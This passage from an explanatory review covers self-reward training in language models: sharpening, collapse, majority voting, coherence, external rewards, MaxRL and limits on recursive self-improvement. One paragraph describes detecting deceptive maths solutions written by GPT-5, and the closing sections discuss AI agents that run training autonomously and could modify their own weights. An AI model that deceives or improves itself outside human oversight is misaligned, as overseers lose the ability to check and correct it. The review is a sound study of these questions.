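Confidence can also become a worse guide while accuracy holds steady. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Sumit, Jahan and Sadeque (2026) fine-tuned a small Qwen model on its own unfiltered answers for five rounds. Accuracy on a separate multiple-choice test barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But among the most confident fifth of the model's answers, which a confidence-based filter would keep, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%.

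The model also became more confident overall, which copying alone should not cause. Sumit and colleagues traced this to training on each answer twice and discarding the least likely tokens during sampling, both ordinary shortcuts. In the one run where they removed both, the model's uncertainty about its own answers stayed flat for five rounds.

### Why the number of problems matters

Amplifying initial mistakes can't fully explain collapse. If the most common answer to every problem stayed the same, as the theorem assumes, it would remain correct wherever it started out correct. For nearly all the rewards to become wrong, the most common answer must have changed on problems where it was initially correct.

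Whether training collapses seems to depend on the number of training problems. He and colleagues saw no collapse in 600 steps with 32 or 128 problems, but consistent collapse with 512 or more. Training on 40 competition problems was also stable, and it improved results on a different competition. They suggest that a small set changes the model only locally. After 600 steps, the model trained on 512 problems had moved about twice as far from its starting point, measured by KL divergence, as the one trained on 32.

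Ding (2026) offers a more precise account in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. In this simplified model, each problem has two possible answers, and its leaning toward one of them has two parts:

$$z_i = u_i + \lambda v$$

The first part, u_i, belongs to problem i alone. The second, v, affects every problem, like a general preference for a certain number or format, and λ is its strength. With N problems, each u_i receives only 1/N of the training signal, but v receives a contribution from all of them. A larger training set therefore slows down the process by which each problem settles on its own answer and gives a shared bias more time to grow. Past a critical number of problems, the bias wins:

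$$N_c \approx \frac{\ln(1/s)}{\lambda^{2}\,\ln(F^{*}/F_0)}$$

The size of the small random imbalance that starts the process is s. F_0 is the average push that a vote initially gives to a problem's leading answer, and F* is the strongest possible push. With three votes per problem, the push is strongest when the leading answer has a probability of 79%. Below that level, a nudge from the shared bias makes the next push stronger, but above it the effect fades. In Ding's equations, a confident starting model can therefore avoid collapse however many problems it trains on. Halving λ quadruples the critical number. Once the shared bias dominates, the model gives every problem the same answer, which earns a perfect voting reward but is no more accurate than a fixed guess.

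Ding also tested the idea on a small Transformer, the type of neural network behind language models. Removing the shared direction prevented collapse entirely and restoring it brought the collapse back, which is good evidence for the mechanism in a small network. The theory is less useful for forecasting, because its predictions for individual runs were no more accurate than always predicting collapse. Rewarding varied answers stopped the drift toward a single answer, but the instability then took another shared form and accuracy still suffered.

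### Training on one question changes the answers to others

The same connection between problems can help. He and colleagues selected 32 problems on which the base model's majority answer was wrong and trained the model on its own majority answers. After 100 steps, the majority answer was still wrong on all 32, but the model's scores on two mathematics competitions had improved.

This result is the main difficulty for the view that self-improvement only concentrates what a model already has. The theorems treat each prompt separately, but here the model concentrated on wrong answers to some problems and got better at others. Something the problems share must have carried over. It might be a habit of finishing responses in the expected format, which other researchers have proposed as the source of the early gains, or a general drop in randomness.

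A smaller experiment supports the second possibility. He et al. trained the model separately on six problems where its highest-scoring response was mostly wrong, and two unseen problems went from wrong to right. On those two, the highest-scoring response had usually been correct in the earlier single-problem runs. Training on other problems may therefore have done little more than make the model favor its highest-scoring response more strongly, which helps wherever that response is correct. If so, sharpening spreads from one prompt to another, and the model could already have produced the new correct answers easily, though two problems are too few to settle the question.

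Qiu and colleagues build the connections between prompts into the theory itself. Their measure, coherence, adds up the log-probability of each answer given the questions and answers before it:

$$\chi = \sum_{n} \log_2 P(a_n \mid a_1, \ldots, a_{n-1})$$

In one of their examples, a model has to name a sauce for burgers and a sauce for fries. It gives mayonnaise on both a probability of 30%. The other 70% is split equally among the four combinations of mustard or something else on the burger and ketchup or something else on the fries. Mustard on burgers and ketchup on fries each have a probability of 35%, so each is more likely than mayonnaise when the questions are considered separately. But mustard with ketchup has a joint probability of only 17.5%, so the most coherent pair is mayonnaise on both. Sharpening each question separately misses this pair, just as greedy decoding can miss the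 most probable response by choosing one token at a time.

Finding the most coherent set of answers exactly is intractable, so the algorithm repeatedly re-answers one question at a time, given the current answers to the others. Debate between two copies of a model, in which each revises its argument after seeing the other's, is a special case with two prompts.

Coherence can reveal differences that log-probability alone misses. Qiu and colleagues had GPT-5 write honest and deceptive solutions to groups of related maths problems, then scored them with a model of only 0.6 billion parameters. The small model gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities, but the honest solutions gained more probability from being read together, so coherence still separated the two groups.

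The theory does not guarantee truth either, since false answers can also fit together. Its main theorem covers learning from some correct answers and many unanswered questions. In that setting, the prior that gives the best value of a particular worst-case bound on accuracy is the one closest to the process that generated the data, which in practice means a pretrained model. Qiu and colleagues warn that the method with the best bound may not be the best method. It remains a conjecture that coherence works without any correct answers in the objective.

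Qiu and colleagues' experiment with a one-billion-parameter Llama model gives modest support. The model revised its answers to 100 GSM8K questions over 40 rounds, and its average accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. On questions outside the set, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%. The best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but identifying that round requires the correct answers. In early trials, the model relied only on its latest answers, and some runs collapsed. Qiu and colleagues reduced the problem by drawing half of the new answers from the model's original context.

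## What feedback from outside the model changes

An answer key, a set of program tests or a proof checker can reward a response to which the base model gives a low probability. In the running example, the third answer has a probability of 4%, and one round of training on log-probability cuts it to 0.7%. Suppose that this answer is correct and that an answer key now supplies the reward, r_task, which is 1 for a correct response and 0 for a wrong one. With the same KL penalty as before, the ideal result of training is

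$$\pi^{*}(y \mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\,\exp(r_{\text{task}}/\beta)$$

With β = 0.2, training multiplies the weight of the correct response by e⁵, or about 148, which raises its probability from 4% to 86%. The correct response overtakes the one that started at 36%, because the factor of 148 exceeds the initial ninefold gap between them.

An external reward also loosens the limit on information. The data-processing inequality assumed that the trained model Z depends on the facts X only by way of the base model Y. Now Z also depends on the rewards R. For n right-or-wrong verdicts, with information measured in bits,

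$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y,R) \le I(X;Y) + n$$

Each right-or-wrong verdict gives the model at most one bit of information, and often much less. If the telephone number that was missing from the training text has ten digits and someone marks only complete guesses, a model guessing at random will need billions of attempts, because nearly every verdict is "wrong" and rules out a single number. If the model guesses one digit at a time and someone marks each digit, ninety guesses are enough. So an external reward can in principle teach a model something new, but only if the model's attempts succeed often enough to earn the reward.

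### The case that base models already had the answers

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by reinforcement learning (RL) on problems with known answers or program tests. Most of the models came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, and the benchmarks covered mathematics, programming and questions about images. The researchers measured pass@k with up to 1,024 tries per problem.

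With one try per problem, the RL-trained models did better. With tens or hundreds of tries, the base models usually caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of technical problems, the base model with 32 billion parameters led by about nine percentage points at 128 tries. The gap also widened as training went on. These are the scores for Qwen2.5-7B during GRPO training on 2,000 olympiad-level problems:

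| | pass@1, training problems | pass@256, training problems | pass@1, new problems | pass@256, new problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 steps | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 steps | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 steps | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, an American school mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 and the RL-trained model solved 19, all of which the base model also solved. On a batch of programming problems, the model solved 23 before RL training and 20 after, including one it had not solved before.

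Lucky guesses don't explain much of this. Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest GSM8K problems the models had solved. They found at least one valid solution for 24 of the base model's 25 problems. In programming, passing every test by chance is nearly impossible.

"Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?" (Yue et al., 2025) concluded that current RL makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably but doesn't give it new ones. The paper's comparison with distillation, which trains a model on a stronger model's worked solutions, supports this. A Qwen model trained on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 stayed well above its base model however many tries each had, so the small model had room to learn more. The evidence is weaker for the claim that the base model already contained all the reasoning paths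 of the RL-trained model, because one of the main tests, which measured the probability the base model assigned to the RL-trained model's responses, covered only two problems.

The results on MATH500, which was not part of the training, are an exception. Six RL algorithms all finished slightly above the base model at 256 tries, scoring 96.4% to 97.4% against its 96.2%. For GRPO, this lead disappeared with longer training.

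### The same training with two different rewards

If an answer key only helped a model concentrate on what it already had, a self-reward ought to do nearly as well. Mittal, Gagnon and Lajoie (2026), in *Beyond Distribution Sharpening*, tested this by training three small models in one RL framework and changing only the objective. In one set of runs, the reward was the base model's log-probability for the whole response. In another, it was whether the final answer was correct. The table gives first-try accuracy, at the best checkpoint and at the end of training:

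| Model and test | Before training | Self-reward, best | Self-reward, end | Task reward, best | Task reward, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B, MATH500 | 38.2% | 40.9% | 1.9% | 51.5% | 51.5% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, MATH500 | 58.3% | 63.5% | 19.6% | 66.8% | 66.9% |
| Qwen3-4B, AIME 2024 | 29.5% | 35.4% | 12.0% | 43.4% | 40.9% |

Training on the self-reward helped at first and then badly damaged the models, while training on the task reward gave larger gains that mostly lasted. The optimiser was working, since the self-reward rose steadily throughout. The runs collapsed because short responses have higher log-probabilities. When Mittal and colleagues forced every training response to the same length, the two 3B models trained on the self-reward ended at 44.5% and 60.0% on MATH500, close to their best scores. The task reward still did better, at 50.6% and 65.8%.

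The comparison is somewhat unfair to self-improvement in general, because plain log-probability was already the weakest self-reward in the 2024 experiments. Majority voting might have lost by less. The gap between the self-reward and the task reward is also smaller when the model gets several tries instead of one. On AIME 2024, pass@16 rose from 45.6% to 60.0% at the self-reward's best checkpoint and to 66.7% at the end of training with the task reward. On two other competitions, the self-reward's best checkpoint came within a few points of the task reward or beat it. A gain at 16 tries therefore doesn't prove that outside feedback was necessary, though choosing the best checkpoint requires a test with known answers.

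Mittal and colleagues also mixed the two influences, with a target of the form

$$\pi^{*} \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}^{\,\alpha}\,\exp(r_{\text{task}}/\beta)$$

With α = 4 and β = 0.01, Qwen2.5-3B ended at 19.4% on MATH500, as bad as with no answer key. With β = 0.0001 it ended at 65.6%. The formula suggests why. An external reward can reverse the model's ranking of responses, but only if it is large enough. With β = 0.01, the reward keeps a correct response ahead of a wrong one only if the wrong one is less than e²⁵ times as likely. If each token has probability 0.9, a wrong response reaches that ratio by being about 240 tokens shorter.

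### Learning from rare successes

The loss of rare solutions in Yue and colleagues' experiments may have come from the way RL usually weighs problems. Ordinary RL maximises p, the chance of a correct response, averaged over problems. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes maximising the average of log p, which expands into

$$\log p = -\sum_{k=1}^{\infty} \frac{(1-p)^k}{k}$$

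Here (1 − p)^k is the chance that k tries all fail. Maximising log p therefore improves results for every number of tries, while ordinary RL keeps only the term for k = 1. Estimating the later terms takes more samples. The method, MaxRL, gets an approximation from the available samples by averaging the training signal over the successful attempts at a problem instead of over all attempts, so a lone success counts for more.

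In the idealised formulas, improvement on a problem that the model solves 1% of the time gets a weight of 1 in ordinary RL, 10 in GRPO and about 14 in MaxRL with 16 attempts. For a problem that the model solves 99% of the time, the weights are 1, 10 and 1. GRPO therefore weights both problems equally, and the paper conjectures that this contributes to the fall in pass@k.

The researchers trained Qwen3 base models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on about 50,000 mathematics problems and tested each on four benchmarks. In seven of the eight combinations of model and benchmark, MaxRL raised pass@k above that of both the base model and the GRPO-trained model, with little or no decline even at very large k. Its first-try accuracy matched or beat GRPO's. With a perfect checker to pick out correct responses, it needed 2.3 to 19.2 times fewer samples than GRPO for the same result. So training with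 an external reward doesn't have to narrow the range of problems a model can solve, and at least part of the narrowing in 2025 came from the training objective.

MaxRL still learns nothing from a problem on which every attempt fails. In *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026) studied how many successes RL needs. They trained tiny models from scratch on millions of games in which a key usually opens a chest, but sometimes the lock has changed and only a hammer works. After the key fails twice, switching to the hammer is the better choice, and the researchers controlled how often the training games included that switch.

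They then trained the models with GRPO, which compares a group of attempts at the same problem. A group teaches the switch only if at least one attempt switches and wins. If q_i is the chance that a single attempt at problem i does this, and each group has N attempts, the expected number of useful groups is

$$S = \sum_{i}\left[1-(1-q_i)^N\right]$$

with one term for each group. About 35 useful groups gave a run an even chance of learning to switch, 10 gave it one chance in ten and 80 gave it nine in ten. In 210 of the runs, 138 learned the switch for none of the nine kinds of obstacle, 53 learned it for all nine, and only 19 were in between.

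The count explains some otherwise odd results. With the same 102,400 attempts, nine runs in ten succeeded with groups of four but only one in ten with groups of 256, because a second success in the same group adds little. When the switch appeared in one of 232 decisions in the training games, every run on the normal budget failed, and RL made the switch even rarer. With four or eight times the budget, 15 of 20 runs learned it, so the switch had seemed "undiscoverable" because the budget was too small.

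Some of the learning also spread to cases where the model had no successes during training. In one run, the model never tried the hammer on one kind of obstacle during training, yet its probability of switching tools on that obstacle rose by 93 percentage points. It had learned a general habit of changing tools after a failure.

The figure of 35 comes from a toy world in which the largest model had only 85 million parameters. If a similar threshold held elsewhere, a solution that appears once in a thousand attempts would need about 2,200 groups of 16, and one that appears once in a million would need about 2.2 million. With an external reward, coverage still matters, but of correct responses specifically, and a larger budget can make up for some missing coverage. On this account, Yue and colleagues' results are compatible with MaxRL's, because RL sharpens when successes are too few or the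 objective gives them too little weight, and extends what the model can do when there are enough of them.

### What a finite number of tries can show

Only someone who can check 1,024 answers can expect to find a solution that appears once in 1,024 tries. A run of 1,024 failures is only weak evidence that the solution is absent, since a success rate as high as 0.3% would produce such a run about 5% of the time. Calling a solution "new" therefore means only that it did not appear in a certain number of earlier tries.

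Average pass@k can also hide that the trained model solves some new problems and no longer solves others. Lists of solved problems are better evidence on this point, and those for AIME 2024 support Yue and colleagues.

Results on short problems may be a poor guide to long tasks. Suppose a task takes 30 steps and the base model gets each step right half the time. If the steps are independent and nobody can check them along the way, the base model completes the task about once in a billion tries. Training that raises the success rate on each step to 95% raises it on the whole task to 21%. This training would look like pure sharpening on a test of single steps, because the base model would almost always get a step right within ten tries, even though it makes the answer to the whole task newly reachable. This matters for recursive self-improvement, because building a better AI system is a very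 long task.

### Does sharpening set a limit on recursive self-improvement?

The theory of sharpening suggests an argument that repeated self-improvement stalls without outside feedback. When a model generates and scores its own responses, training adds no information about the world. Sharpening by log-probability keeps the model's ranking of whole responses, so it never moves a response above one the model rated higher. Each round also makes the model more certain, until it nearly always gives the response the base model already preferred and further rounds change almost nothing.

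Huang, Block and colleagues don't draw this inference in their 2024 paper, whose theorems concern the resources needed to reach the top response. The argument is still correct for exact maximum-likelihood sharpening on a fixed set of prompts, and real runs often collapse well before they reach certainty. The problem is extending the argument to AI systems in general.

A bound on information does not limit discovery, as the cipher and AlphaZero examples showed. A proof follows from its axioms, so finding one adds no information in Shannon's sense. A proof checker is a short program, and the axioms and rules already determine its verdicts. A system using one could in principle keep proving new theorems for as long as it had computing power, without changing the bound. The checker would help by ranking a correct proof above a wrong one to which the model had assigned a higher probability. Other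 questions, such as whether a drug works or how fast a new chip runs, do need information from outside, and no amount of computing on old data can replace the measurement.

A system can run without people and still get feedback from outside its model. Zenil and colleagues distinguish a system that works without human labour from one whose evidence, targets and judgements all come from the same model. An automated laboratory could run experiments and read its instruments for years without human help, and the results could still prove its model wrong. A program that fails its tests can also show that the model that wrote it was wrong.

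The point about certainty holds for the prompts used in training. A system that moves on to harder problems will be uncertain again, so it won't necessarily run out of things to learn. But if it also grades its own answers to those problems, the shared biases that cause collapse can spread to them too.

### Bounded and open-ended improvement

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026) surveys 1,250 papers and divides the field along similar lines. Bounded self-refinement improves a system against a fixed, external evaluator. Open-ended recursive self-improvement also changes the criteria for improvement or the process that produces it, with no fixed check outside the system. Nearly all the papers study the bounded kind. The survey also finds that self-improvement works best with the strongest checks, such as formal proof, and worst when a model assesses itself.

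Among the theoretical limits, the survey cites an impossibility result by Zenil, according to which self-training can't improve without bound unless it includes "symbolic model synthesis" or a stream of external signal that never vanishes. In the current version of their paper, Zenil and colleagues call their thesis "narrower than a universal impossibility theorem" and correct the condition about the external signal.

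Their correction is easy to follow in a simple model, in which each new generation mixes a share g of outside data with its predecessor's outputs. After t rounds, the fraction of the original error that remains is

$$\prod_{s=1}^{t}(1-g_s)$$

If the outside share falls as 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, it reaches 1% in round 99. By then only 1% of the original error remains, and it keeps shrinking. If the share falls faster, as 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the error never falls below half its original size. The error can therefore shrink toward zero even as the outside share does, as long as the sum of the shares over all rounds grows without limit. This model describes how well a system can match a fixed source of data, so it has little bearing on whether a system could surpass that source.

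The other condition is also less restrictive than it sounds. Zenil and colleagues use "symbolic model synthesis" to mean building explicit objects, such as programs, equations or causal models, and testing their consequences. A neural network that does this meets the condition. The requirement amounts to having some test of a proposed change other than how well it reproduces the current model's outputs, and a system that writes and runs code already has such a test.

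Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026) propose a different barrier in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*. They argue that a system can improve itself fully autonomously only if it has a sufficiently complete description of itself and can simulate how it works, much as John von Neumann's self-reproducing machines carried their own blueprints. They see no evidence that current language models can do this, and note that existing self-improvement systems level off quickly and depend on outside benchmarks. But they present the threshold as a hypothesis, and their assessment of current models doesn't follow from the mathematics alone. It is also unclear how much the barrier would matter in practice. Human researchers have built better models without being able to simulate them in their heads, and an AI agent with access to its own weights and training code could improve itself by experiment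 too.

### Current practice

A-Evolve-Training is the closest thing to a full loop in the survey. It ran the later training of a 30-billion-parameter model for several weeks with no human in the loop, proposing changes to the data and methods, launching the training runs and deciding what to keep. It scored 0.86 on a public leaderboard, against 0.87 for the best human entry. Partway through, its internal score kept reaching new highs while its external results did not improve. The system detected this and began to treat a high internal score as a warning, a correction it could not have made with the internal score alone. People had still chosen the objective and the range of changes it could try, so in Chen, Wang and Qu's terms this was mostly bounded improvement.

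AI companies now use agents for much of the work of building their next models. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measured how coding agents speed up AI research and where they still fall short. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that the agents, unaided, completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. OpenAI still describes people as central to the process.

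The sharpening argument doesn't cover this work, because the agents run code and experiments whose results don't come from the model's own probabilities. The figures also don't show that improvement is compounding, since an agent can complete twice as many tasks without doubling the pace of research, especially if the remaining tasks delay everything else.

Computing power may be a tighter limit than information. Chen, Wang and Qu describe a study by the economists Whitfill and Wu, who used data on four AI companies from 2014 to 2024 to estimate whether research labour can replace computing power. In one version of their model it can, so AI researchers could speed up progress through better software alone. In the other, which accounts for the growing size of frontier experiments, the two are complements, so extra AI researchers would spend much of their time waiting for computers.
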